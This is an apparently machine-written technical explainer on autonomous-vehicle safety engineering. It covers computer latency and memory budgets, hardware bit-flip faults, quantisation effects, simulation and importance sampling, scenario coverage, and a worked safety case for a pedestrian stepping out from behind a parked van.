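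A chip's speed is not evidence of safety either. Four Turing chips have a combined rating of 3,000 TOPS, 22 times the 136 TOPS of four EyeQ6 High chips, but nobody can tell from these ratings which vehicle misses fewer pedestrians. A faster chip improves safety only if the developer uses the extra speed for a safety improvement, such as processing more images per second or running a second channel. ITHome reported Musk's statement that AI4 already allows safety far beyond that of human drivers, but this claim needs crash data to support it.

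### A time budget

The robotaxi in the van scene begins to brake half a second after the pedestrian appears. Suppose the sensors and the computer take 300 milliseconds of this, and the brakes need the other 200 to build up pressure. At 40 km/h, the first part alone costs

11.1 m/s × 0.3 s = 3.3 metres

before braking starts. If engineers cut the 300 milliseconds to 100, the impact speed falls from about 21 km/h to about 5 km/h, and with a total delay of 0.28 seconds the vehicle stops just in time. If the computer instead takes 300 milliseconds longer than planned, the impact speed rises to 32 km/h. A larger network that detects people slightly better can therefore make the vehicle more dangerous.

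Engineers divide the time among exposing and reading out the image, cleaning it up, running the detector, combining the sensor data, and planning and checking the path. Some stages can overlap. Waymo's chip starts processing an image while the camera is still reading it out, staying only a few hundred lines behind. It also cleans up night images by combining several frames, which takes longer, so the designers have to weigh a clearer view of a pedestrian against the delay.

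The average delay is a poor measure here, for the same reason that an average miss rate is. If a computer responds in 100 milliseconds 9,999 times out of 10,000 and takes one second the other time, its average delay is almost exactly 100 milliseconds. But if the slow response comes in the van scene, the vehicle covers 11.1 of the 12 metres before the computer responds. Slow responses may also be more common in busy streets, where there are more objects to process. Waymo designed its chip to run fixed sequences of instructions with no branches and no caches (small memories that speed up most accesses but not all), which makes its timing easier to predict. Engineers should still measure the slowest responses on a hot computer with every program running, and set a deadline after which a monitor treats a late response as a fault.

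### A memory budget

Vision-language-action models run into a different limit when they write their explanations. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights again. A model with 10 gigabytes of weights, on a chip that reads 270 gigabytes a second, can produce at most

270 / 10 = 27 tokens per second

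Generating a 20-token explanation would take about 0.74 seconds, during which the robotaxi would travel 8.2 metres. The actual delay would be longer because cameras and other networks use the same memory.

The multiplying circuits would be almost idle. At one byte per weight, the model has 10 billion weights, and each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight. At 27 tokens a second, that is 0.54 trillion operations per second, or about 0.05 percent of a 1,000-TOPS rating. Doubling the TOPS would not increase the token rate, but the 546 GB/s memory bandwidth NIO quotes would allow 54 tokens a second.

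Data centres partly avoid the problem by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them, whereas a car has only one scene to process. On-chip memory is much faster, but the 64 megabytes in Waymo's chip would hold less than 1 percent of this model. Waymo divides its sensor fusion models into parts that fit in that memory and, as ServeTheHome reports, leaves the language model for tasks that can wait. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 would double the limit to 54 tokens per second but make the model less exact.

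### When the computer gets a number wrong

Hardware faults can make even a fast computer calculate incorrectly. In a bit flip, or soft error, a disturbance such as a neutron from cosmic radiation changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The circuit is undamaged, and writing the number again clears the error. A permanent fault remains after rewriting. For example, a worn connection can leave one multiplying circuit stuck at zero, which corrupts the same part of every image. Either kind of fault can cause silent data corruption, in which the program keeps running and gives a wrong answer without warning.

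Silent corruption is well known in data centres. *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Hochschild, Turner, Mogul and colleagues at Google, reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Some of these cores made mistakes only in certain calculations, so ordinary tests missed them. Vehicle chips go through different tests, but they endure more heat and vibration.

The harm a flipped bit does depends on its position in the number. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, turns 0.5 into about 170 trillion trillion trillion, which can outweigh every other number in the calculation. An 8-bit integer can only range from −128 to 127, so a flip cannot cause an error that large, but flipping the top bit still turns 5 into −123.

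Researchers measure the effect by fault injection, which means deliberately changing bits and observing the result. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo, Kaya and colleagues flipped individual bits in the weights of 19 image-recognition networks. In most of the networks, at least one single-bit flip cut accuracy by more than 90 percent. They estimated that in larger networks, 40 to 50 percent of the weights contained a bit whose flip would lower accuracy by more than 10 percent. If each of those weights has one such bit out of 32, a random flip has roughly a 1-in-70 chance of doing that much damage.

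Networks with 8-bit weights are harder to break by accident. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan flipped bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but 13 flips chosen by a search program lowered it from 69.8 to 0.1 percent. Random faults and deliberate attacks therefore need separate analyses.

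Both experiments measured accuracy on single images, and a vehicle can often recover from one bad image. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee, Tsai and colleagues (2019) tested complete driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulation. They injected faults at random for several weeks and found none that were dangerous. They then built a statistical model of how faults spread through the software and affect the car's motion, and used it to pick faults that would leave the car too little room to stop. This search found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours.

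Most random faults were harmless because the software soon recalculated everything from new sensor data. The dangerous ones occurred when the car had little safety margin, such as when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. A long run of random fault injections without a collision is therefore weak evidence that a computer tolerates faults, and developers need to inject faults during critical encounters.

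### What ASIL D allows

Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. For a function graded ASIL D, the ISO 26262 target is fewer than 10 FIT for random hardware failures that would make the function dangerous. This target applies to the combined failures of the sensors, computer, wiring and brakes that perform the function. Under the standard, the design should also control at least 99 percent of the faults that could cause danger by themselves, and at least 90 percent of the faults that stay hidden until a second fault occurs.

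To see what this means for a fleet, assume that bit flips affect each vehicle's computer at a rate of 1,000 FIT, or one per million hours. A fleet of 4,488 vehicles running 15 hours a day accumulates 67,320 hours daily, so it would see one upset about every

1,000,000 / 67,320 ≈ 15 days

At 10 FIT, the interval would be about four years. If every upset were dangerous, the safeguards would have to catch more than 99 percent of them to bring the rate below the target.

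How long an error lasts matters as much as how often one occurs. A flip in a temporary result affects one cycle, and the chance that one occurs during the 1.1 seconds of a given van encounter is about one in three billion. A flip in a stored weight remains until the computer reloads the weights. If it reloads them once a day, at the start of 15 hours of driving, a flipped weight stays in use for 7.5 hours on average. At any moment, about 7.5 in every million vehicles on the road would be driving with a damaged network. If the damage always made the detector miss the pedestrian, this fault alone would cause three quarters of the collisions allowed by the target of one in 100,000 encounters. Most flips do far less harm, but this worst case is why designers protect the memory that holds the weights.

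### Detecting and surviving a fault

The usual protection for memory is an error-correcting code. A common version adds 8 check bits to every group of 64 data bits, which lets the hardware correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. This almost eliminates damaged weights, provided the hardware reads and repairs the memory often enough to prevent two flips from building up in the same group. The code cannot detect a multiplication error that occurred before the chip stored the result.

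Lockstep detects calculation errors by running the same instructions on two identical processor cores and comparing their outputs with a circuit. A mismatch shows that one core is wrong but not which one, so the system usually stops relying on the pair. Because lockstep takes two cores to do the work of one, chip makers mostly reserve it for a safety island, a small separate part of the chip that monitors the rest. NVIDIA's Orin has four lockstep pairs in its island. AIVON's *Analysis of NIO 5nm Autonomous Driving Chip NX9031* describes this as the common way to reach ASIL D and names two Qualcomm chips that use it, the SA8255 and SA8755. NVIDIA's Thor development computer has a separate Renesas microcontroller beside the main chip. RAP1 has eight real-time cores, and Henry, in *Rivian’s autonomy breakthrough built with Arm*, refers to processors dedicated to safety functions.

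A safety island has far too little computing power to rerun the neural networks. In Horizon's Journey 6P, the ASIL D microcontroller has about 2 percent of the main cores' general-purpose processing speed, and the main cores run networks much more slowly than the matrix units do. The island can check whether an answer arrived on time, whether memory reported an error and whether the matrix units still give the right result for a stored test image. The test image check finds a stuck circuit but will usually miss a brief bit flip.

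Software can also limit the damage that bit flips do inside the network. Engineers record the largest value each layer produces on normal data, then cap anything above it. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2021), Chen, Li and Pattabiraman found that this made networks between 3 and 50 times as resilient to injected bit flips, with little extra computation. The cap doesn't correct errors that stay within the normal range, such as one that lowers a pedestrian's score below the detection threshold.

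After detecting a fault, a Level 4 vehicle still has to drive to a safe stop, so it needs a second working computer. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz robotaxi splits its four EyeQ6 High chips between two control units. If one unit burns out, the other can bring the vehicle to the roadside or keep it going slowly, according to a Mobileye representative in Mobility Engineering Tech's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. Waymo compares its computer to two engines that normally share the work, each able to take over from the other.

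Sharing the work makes full use of both computers, but if one fails, the car loses part of its processing power. The remaining computer may have to stop running the slower models, slow the car and end the trip. Engineers need to test this reduced mode in traffic, including the moment of the switch, when the car may have no computer in control.

Two computers doing different work also cannot check each other's results. Each can detect when the other stops responding, but if one keeps running and computes a wrong position for a pedestrian, the error will go undetected unless a second calculation covers the same pedestrian. Running every network on both computers would allow their outputs to be compared, but would roughly double the computing required. It would not help when the network itself fails to recognise a pedestrian, because both copies would miss them.

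### Lower precision makes a different model

Engineers usually train a network at high precision and then quantise it for the vehicle, which means rounding its numbers to a small set of allowed values. For a weight w and a step size s, the chip stores the integer

q = round(w / s)

and uses s · q in place of w. If the largest weight is 1, an 8-bit version has steps of 1/127, or about 0.008, and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.047. A 4-bit version has steps of 1/7, or about 0.14, and the same weight becomes zero. The rounding errors of millions of weights partly cancel, so average accuracy may hardly change, but the result is still a different function from the one the engineers trained.

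Rounding errors matter most for objects whose scores are close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, lowering a clearly visible pedestrian's score from 0.95 to 0.93 has no effect, but lowering a half-hidden pedestrian's score from 0.51 to 0.49 means the planner no longer receives that detection. Engineers choose the step sizes for rounding from sample data. If the samples contain few night scenes, values that occur at night may fall outside the chosen range, and the chip will replace them with the nearest limit of that range.

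Quantising a model can change which pedestrians it misses without changing how many it misses, so comparing total miss rates is not enough. Suppose the original and quantised models each miss 100 pedestrians in 10,000 test encounters, but the original detected 40 of those that the quantised model misses. The totals would match even if most of those 40 were children or people in dark coats. Engineers should therefore run both versions on the same encounters, examine every pedestrian that only the quantised version misses, and repeat the tests for each group and condition. They should also redo anything derived from the original model, such as its calibration or a formal proof.

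NVIDIA supports quantisation-aware training, which applies the rounding during training so that the network's weights can adjust to compensate. Waymo, according to ServeTheHome, favours higher precision to preserve detail, although its chip runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. With either approach, developers still need to test the version that will run in the vehicle. The same applies to the compiler, which translates a network into instructions for the chip. Waymo's compiler divides the network and manages numerical accuracy, so an update to it can change the outputs even if the weights stay the same.

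### What a chip's safety certificate covers

The safety claims in the table differ in strength. Evertiq's *EV maker Nio has developed a 5nm processor for self-driking* reports that the whole NX9031 complies with ASIL D requirements. Horizon claims ASIL D for a microcontroller inside its chip. NVIDIA states that Thor "supports up to ISO 26262 ASIL-D use cases", which means that a carmaker can use it in an ASIL D system, though each part may not meet the grade on its own. ISO 26262 allows engineers to meet an ASIL D requirement with two parts that each meet a lower grade, but the carmaker has to demonstrate that the parts are sufficiently independent.

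A chip maker also has to certify its product before it knows which vehicle will use it, so the certificate depends on assumptions about temperature, power supply, how often software runs the self-tests and how quickly the vehicle reacts to an alarm. If Waymo's 60°C coolant were hotter than the chip maker had assumed, the calculated failure rate would no longer apply. TSMC and Samsung turn Tesla's AI5 design into slightly different physical circuits, so test results on timing and failure rates from one version may not hold for the other.

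Even a chip that meets every assumption cannot correct errors in the network it runs. If a trained network gives the pedestrian beside the van a score of 0.3, an ASIL D chip will reliably output 0.3. Hardware faults did not contribute to the Uber or Cruise crashes.

At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, 10 FIT corresponds to one dangerous hardware failure in two billion miles. A detector that cannot detect one pedestrian in 1,000 would fail in the van scene once every million miles, or 2,000 times as often. A developer whose chip already meets the hardware target will therefore usually improve safety more by identifying the pedestrians its detector misses than by lowering the chip's failure rate.

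## Testing before launch: simulation, scenarios and miles

Once the sensors, models and computer work together, the developer has to test whether the whole vehicle meets its target. If the developer relied on driving alone, the vehicle would have to cover an enormous distance to provide convincing evidence about rare collisions.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle fails in each encounter with probability p, independently of the other encounters. The probability that it gets through n encounters without a failure is

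(1 − p)ⁿ

If this is 5 percent or less, a clean record would be surprising, so the developer can rule out a failure rate as high as p with 95 percent confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. In other words, n encounters without a failure put the rate below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

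In the van scene, showing that a vehicle meets the target of one collision in 100,000 encounters requires 300,000 encounters without a collision. At one encounter per 1,000 miles, that takes 300 million miles. One collision along the way raises the requirement to about 474,000 encounters. Even a robotaxi twice as safe as the target has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300,000 encounters without a collision.

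In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table gives the distances they calculated for 95 percent confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, given a record with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
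| The rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row also assumes that the developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before launch through test driving alone.

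### Fleets that have since driven that far

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its fleet was adding more than 4 million miles a week, so it would have passed 275 million in July. Tesla's customers have driven much further using its driver-assistance software. Internet Info Agency (2026) put their total above 10 billion miles in May, and Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026) cites posts that put it above 13 billion in August.

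Tesla's 13 billion supervised miles measure the combined safety of the driver and the software, because a person can correct the software's mistakes. According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, the company had also driven about 380,000 miles without supervision by mid-2026. Even if one accepts Tesla's definition of "notable", zero incidents over that distance only puts their rate below about one per 127,000 miles, with 95% confidence by the rule of three.

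Waymo's cars drove without such supervision, but they drove nearly all of their miles after launch and with many versions of the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have to keep its software unchanged for 75 weeks to collect 300 million miles on one version. Miles driven with earlier versions are still relevant to a new one, but somebody has to argue that the changes have not made it worse.

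The standards do not give a practical test distance either. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in ISO 21448 for automatic emergency braking. Engineers divide the distance people drive each year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. The system must brake for no reason less than once in that distance. For higher levels of automation, this method requires more test driving than anyone can complete before launch.

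### Replays and near misses

Developers can learn more from the miles they drive by simulating what might have happened. During road tests, a trained operator takes over when the vehicle seems about to make a mistake, which may prevent a crash but also hides whether there would have been one. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated how each of these events would have continued without the operator and published the predicted contacts along with the real ones.

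Waymo also replays old drives with new software, which covers far more miles than its test cars could drive with each version. This is a good way to find situations that the previous version handled and the new one does not. As with replayed traffic in training, once the new software chooses a different path, the recording no longer matches what would have happened.

Testers can also use surrogate measures, which count events more common than collisions, such as hard braking or passing a pedestrian with less than a second to spare. If the robotaxi had 100 near misses for every collision, the target of one collision in 100,000 encounters would correspond to one near miss in 1,000, and about 3 million miles could provide useful evidence instead of 300 million.

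This calculation depends on the ratio of 100 to 1, which has to come from earlier data and can change when the software changes. A new detector might spot most pedestrians sooner, which would reduce near misses, but never detect people in dark coats. The vehicle would then hit some of them without a run of near misses to warn the developer. Surrogate measures are therefore better for finding problems than for proving that collisions are rare.

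### Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver

Developers can also skip the uneventful miles and test only difficult situations. A scenario catalogue lists these situations, each first described in plain words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle". Engineers then decide which quantities can vary, for instance the vehicle's speed and the distance to the pedestrian, and choose exact values, such as 40 km/h and 12 metres, to get a test they can repeat. With ten values for each of eight quantities, this entry would produce 100 million tests, so engineers have to select representative ones.

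*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest published collision avoidance test for a robotaxi. The test covers conflicts that another road user starts and excludes faults in the vehicle. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company derives its scenarios from research on human driving, events on public roads and a systematic list of driving skills.

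Waymo stages many of the scenarios on a test track, using dummies where a person would be in danger, and records the sensor data. It then runs each new software version on these recordings in a simulator. Engineers can shift the other road users in a recording to create a closer conflict than would be safe to stage. They simulate the whole scene, including the sensor data, when a track test would be too dangerous or would need something like a tram crossing.

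The benchmark is the model of an unimpaired, attentive driver that Waymo uses in its launch reviews. Its reaction times come from data on real drivers, but no real driver could match its performance all the time. It never looks away, and it gets the best result of braking, swerving left or swerving right, whereas a person has to choose one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's action. Waymo makes the model react faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the comparison stricter.

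Some scenarios are so easy or so hard that a good driver and a poor one would get the same result. To check for this, Kusano and colleagues ran the model with several reaction times. If slower reactions did not cause significantly more collisions in a group of scenarios, they added more scenarios to that group.

For the launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of them with pedestrians or cyclists, and divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict. The robotaxi had to do at least as well as the model on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury, in each group and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall. It passed, but Kusano and colleagues do not give the number of collisions in each group, so readers cannot tell how narrow the margins were.

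The new software did worse in one group of scenarios, where pedestrians crossed in front of the vehicle and it had more collisions than the old version. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered this more cautious and made no changes, since the vehicle still met the criteria. A count of near misses might well have favoured the new version, so counting collisions and counting near misses can lead to different conclusions about which software is safer.

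The test also gives little indication of how often the robotaxi will crash, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how common they are. A vehicle could pass even if the few scenarios it fails are the most frequent conflicts in the city.

### Sampling dangerous cases more often

To estimate a crash rate, a simulation has to reflect how often each situation occurs. Simulating ordinary traffic does this but spends most of the computing time on situations that aren't dangerous. Waymo (2020) reported more than 15 billion simulated miles. If a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van once every 1,000 miles, the assumed rate, that distance would contain 15 million encounters, few of them dangerous. Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common in the simulation, then gives each one less weight in the result to compensate.

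For example, suppose the robotaxi now slows down beside parked vans and avoids everyone who walks out, but hits 1 in 200 of the people who run out. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is running, the true collision rate is

0.001 × 0.005 = 0.000005

or one in 200,000 encounters, half the permitted rate. A simulation of 10,000 ordinary encounters would include about ten runners and would probably end without a collision. If engineers make half of the pedestrians run, the simulation includes 5,000 runners and about 25 collisions. Each case gets the weight

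w = real probability / simulated probability

which is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 for a runner and 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, for a walker. The estimated collision rate is the sum of the weights of the collisions divided by the number of encounters:

25 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.000005

This matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million encounters to produce 25 collisions, 500 times as many.

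However, the saving depends on knowing which scenarios are dangerous. If the robotaxi hit a single walker, the estimate would rise by 2 / 10,000, which is 20 times the permitted rate. If it hit none of the 5,000 walkers, the rule of three would only put their collision rate below 0.06 percent, which is 60 times the permitted rate. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the robotaxi rarely hits walkers. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests of language models. The estimate becomes erratic when a few failures carry most of the weight, and it can miss failures that the altered sampling rarely produces.

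The estimate also depends on accurate real-world probabilities. If one pedestrian in 200 runs, rather than the assumed one in 1,000, the true collision rate is five times the estimate and the vehicle misses its target.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to whole streets in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They build simulated traffic from recordings of human driving, make the surrounding road users create dangerous situations more often, and reweight the crashes to get an unbiased crash rate. They combine this with a fixed set of scenarios modelled on a driving test. An outside body could run both without seeing the developer's software. But the method is designed to assess the decisions of a vehicle that is otherwise working properly, so it is less suited to finding perception errors such as failing to detect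 a pedestrian.

Developers can also use learned models to search for failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system with two such methods. Adaptive stress testing learns which disturbances, such as errors in the perceived position of a pedestrian, lead to a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling uses a generative model, similar to those that create images, to produce failures directly. Both found rare failures where ordinary random simulation had found none. This is good evidence that they work on real products as well as on simple research planners. However, a list of failures does not give a crash rate, and engineers have to check that each disturbance could happen on a real road.

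### Showing that a simulator is credible

A simulated collision rate is useful only if the simulator behaves enough like the real world. The most direct check is to run the same software through the same scenario in both. Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of its scenarios on a track with soft dummies. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track. In most runs, the simulated vehicle must also be level with or ahead of the real one at any given moment, so that the simulator does not make the vehicle slow down sooner than it really would.

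These requirements make the simulator more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. But with only 70 comparisons, even if the simulator were not too optimistic in any of them, it could still be too optimistic in up to about 4 percent of similar scenarios, by the rule of three. The comparisons also use pedestrian and cyclist dummies, because the vehicle may hit them, so they do not directly test the simulator on collisions with other vehicles, which make up about half the catalogue.

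The simulator must also reproduce the computer's delays. Waymo assigns each software module a delay that the real module exceeds only 5 percent of the time. This overstates the delay in most encounters but leaves out the slowest responses. When Kusano and colleagues ran the same software about ten times, the collision score usually varied by less than 1.5 percent of the scenarios in a group. This shows that the simulator is consistent, which is necessary for accuracy but does not guarantee it.

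Perception is the hardest part to simulate. Some simulators give the planner a list of exact object positions, so the test leaves out the detector. Others generate artificial camera images and lidar points, but a network may respond differently to these than to real data. Suppose the detector finds an artificial pedestrian 0.2 seconds sooner than a real one because the artificial pedestrian has an unusually clear outline. The simulated robotaxi would hit the pedestrian at 21 km/h, while the real one would hit them at 29 km/h. Artificial images can also make a detector look worse than it is, and developers may then spend time fixing errors that never occur on the road.

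Recorded sensor data reduce this gap. Waymo has relied on them for that reason, but it has used more artificial data as its simulation has improved. Developers can measure the gap by recreating real scenes in the simulator and running the detector on both versions. They should compare the results pedestrian by pedestrian and separately for each condition, as with a quantised model. Waymo repeated its whole San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation in simulated light fog, but the result applies to real fog only if the simulated fog affects the sensors the same way.

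Simulated road users need checking as well. If a developer trains them on the same recordings as the planner, any behaviour missing from the recordings may also be missing from the simulator. For example, a planner that was never trained on people running out from behind a van can still do well in simulation, because no simulated pedestrian does this.

UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), which accompanies the UN rules for driverless vehicles, covers credibility frameworks for simulation, which set out what a simulator is for, how the developer checked it and how large its errors are. The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-fail tests, and much of the evidence will come from the manufacturer's own simulator. An approval authority needs a credibility framework to judge those results, because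 it has to know where the simulator is accurate. The guidance also covers confirmatory tests, which can check some of the manufacturer's claims.

### Estimating what the catalogue leaves out

Even an accurate simulator cannot test a situation that nobody has put into it. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. Nobody has a complete list of these, so nobody can calculate coverage directly. Researchers have proposed several ways around this.

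Engineers can find gaps in their tests if they describe scenarios by their features and look for missing combinations. For example, four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five road layouts and six pedestrian movements make 360 combinations. If the test drives contain 290 of them, engineers can examine the other 70 and decide which are possible. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) provides a formal way to do this. The method gives engineers specific scenarios to add, but it cannot reveal a feature they never thought to include, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a lorry.

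High coverage can be misleading. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from a set of motorway recordings and showed that 100 percent coverage was possible under certain conditions. That figure measures how well the scenarios cover the chosen categories and recordings, but the paper leaves whether the recordings themselves are complete to future research. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that methods for choosing combinations of parameters lack a systematic way to decide how much coverage is meaningful.

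Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method from the 1950s, estimates how much is missing without identifying it. It uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

probability that the next event is a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / total events

If a fleet records 10,000 conflicts and 50 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next conflict is a new kind is about 50 / 10,000, or 0.5 percent. At one conflict per 1,000 miles, the fleet would meet a new kind about every 200,000 miles. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that have occurred fewer than a chosen number of times, since a model may need many examples to handle a situation reliably. The paper deals with machine learning in general rather than driving.

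The estimate depends on what counts as a new kind of conflict. If engineers treat a pedestrian behind a van and one behind a lorry as different kinds, more kinds will have occurred only once and the estimate will rise. The formula also assumes that future conflicts come from the same conditions as past ones, so it does not apply to a new city. It does not show how dangerous the missing kinds are.

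A third approach is to compare the catalogue with new events from the road. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 operator takeovers for which simulation predicted a collision after another road user's action. The catalogue did not cover 106 of them, or 25 percent, even though Waymo had built it from years of driving and crash databases. In 46 of the missing cases, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. This is the most convincing of the three methods for a robotaxi because it uses real surprises from the area where the vehicle will operate. But the sample contains only events that a test fleet has already encountered, so it may leave out hazards that occur once in 100 million miles.

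All three methods need data from the road, which is one reason simulation has not made road tests unnecessary. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed ways to reduce road testing under ISO 21448, including importance sampling. They found that every one had gaps or other serious weaknesses and that none could fully replace road testing.

### Re-using a test after a failed build

Even a good test becomes less informative when developers reuse it. Suppose a version of the software, called a build, fails 10 of 1,000 test scenarios. Developers fix those 10 cases, and the new build passes the same 1,000 scenarios. By the rule of three, its failure rate would appear to be below 0.3 percent. But if each fix works only for the exact scenario that failed, the build will still fail about 1 percent of new scenarios.

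New scenarios for each attempt solve this problem but not the effect of repeated chances. A build that fails exactly once in 100,000 encounters has a 5 percent chance of getting through 300,000 without a failure. If a developer submits 20 such builds, each on new encounters, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Each test would have to be about twice as long, at 600,000 encounters, to keep the overall chance of a false pass across 20 attempts at about 5 percent. Developers therefore need to record every attempt, including failed ones.

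Kusano and colleagues prefer a fixed set of scenarios because it lets them compare one release with the next. Waymo also uses the set to check individual software changes during development. Both uses are reasonable, but they give engineers many opportunities to adapt the software to the test. A separate team could hold back part of the catalogue for the launch decision, as with a detector's verification data, and replace any scenario once the developers have seen its result. The replacements could come from the scenarios that Waymo keeps adding from the road, provided the developers do not train the software on them first.

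## Building the safety case and getting it accepted

Before launching a robotaxi, its developer collects perception results, fault analyses, simulated collisions and road miles. None of these alone shows that the vehicle is safe enough, so the developer connects them in a safety case. The standard UL 4600, as quoted by Favarò and colleagues, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Older industries often adopted safety cases after a disaster. Britain, for example, began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

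### Claims, arguments and evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds at least 95 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes a fact. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance because the test images resemble the streets where the vehicle will drive. Without the argument, a reader cannot tell whether a good test result will carry over to the road.

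Each claim also needs a context, which includes the ODD, the vehicle, its computer and the software version. When a claim is too broad to support directly, engineers divide it into sub-claims and explain why the sub-claims together are enough to support it.

A careful safety case also records the doubts that could defeat it, called defeaters. For example, the test report may be wrong because annotators missed some pedestrians. The argument may fail because the test images come from another country. A crash may show that the claim is false even though the evidence looked good. Engineers can answer a doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim so that the doubt no longer applies, or leave it open for whoever approves the launch to consider.

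### A small safety case for the parked van

Suppose the top claim is that when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the robotaxi hits them in at most 10 of every million encounters. The context is one software version on one type of vehicle, driving on city streets inside its ODD and slowing down beside parked vans. The context has to include slowing down because at 40 km/h the robotaxi would hit a pedestrian who appears 12 metres ahead, even with perfect perception.

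The argument is that every collision has one of four causes, so the developer can set a limit for each cause and add the limits together. If two causes overlap, the sum counts some collisions twice, so it is too high, which is safer than too low. The figures below are assumed and continue the earlier examples.

| Cause of the collision | Limit per million encounters | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
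| The pedestrian runs out and the vehicle cannot stop in time | 7 | 10,000 simulated encounters, half of them with runners, and 25 collisions | More than one pedestrian in 1,000 may run |
| The pedestrian walks out and the vehicle responds badly | 0.5 | 6 million simulated encounters without a collision | Real brakes and pedestrians may behave differently |
| Neither sensor channel reports the pedestrian in time | 2 | 3,000 recorded encounters, each with a different pedestrian, and no failure in either channel | One cause may defeat both channels |
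| A hardware fault corrupts the output | 0.5 | Error-correcting memory, checked by fault injection | Some faults may escape detection |
| Total | 10 | | |

For runners, the simulation gave a best estimate of 5 collisions per million encounters. The count of 25 collisions behind this estimate could be low by chance, and the 95 percent upper limit on the expected count is about 35. Each collision with a runner has a weight of 0.002, so the upper limit on the collision rate is 35 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 7 per million. For walkers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 / 6,000,000, or 0.5 per million.

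In the earlier worst case, flipped weights in unprotected memory caused 7.5 collisions per million encounters. To bring that rate within the hardware limit, the memory protection has to correct at least 14 of every 15 flips, which is a modest requirement for error-correcting memory.

The claim about the two sensor channels is the weakest part of the safety case. With no failures in 3,000 encounters, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that each channel fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. If both failed at that rate and independently, they would fail together in one encounter per million. The limit is 2 per million, which leaves one per million for failures with a shared cause, so at most 0.1 percent of each channel's failures may have a cause that also defeats the other. If that share were 5 percent, as assumed earlier, joint failures would reach 51 per million and the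 total would be 59, about six times the target.

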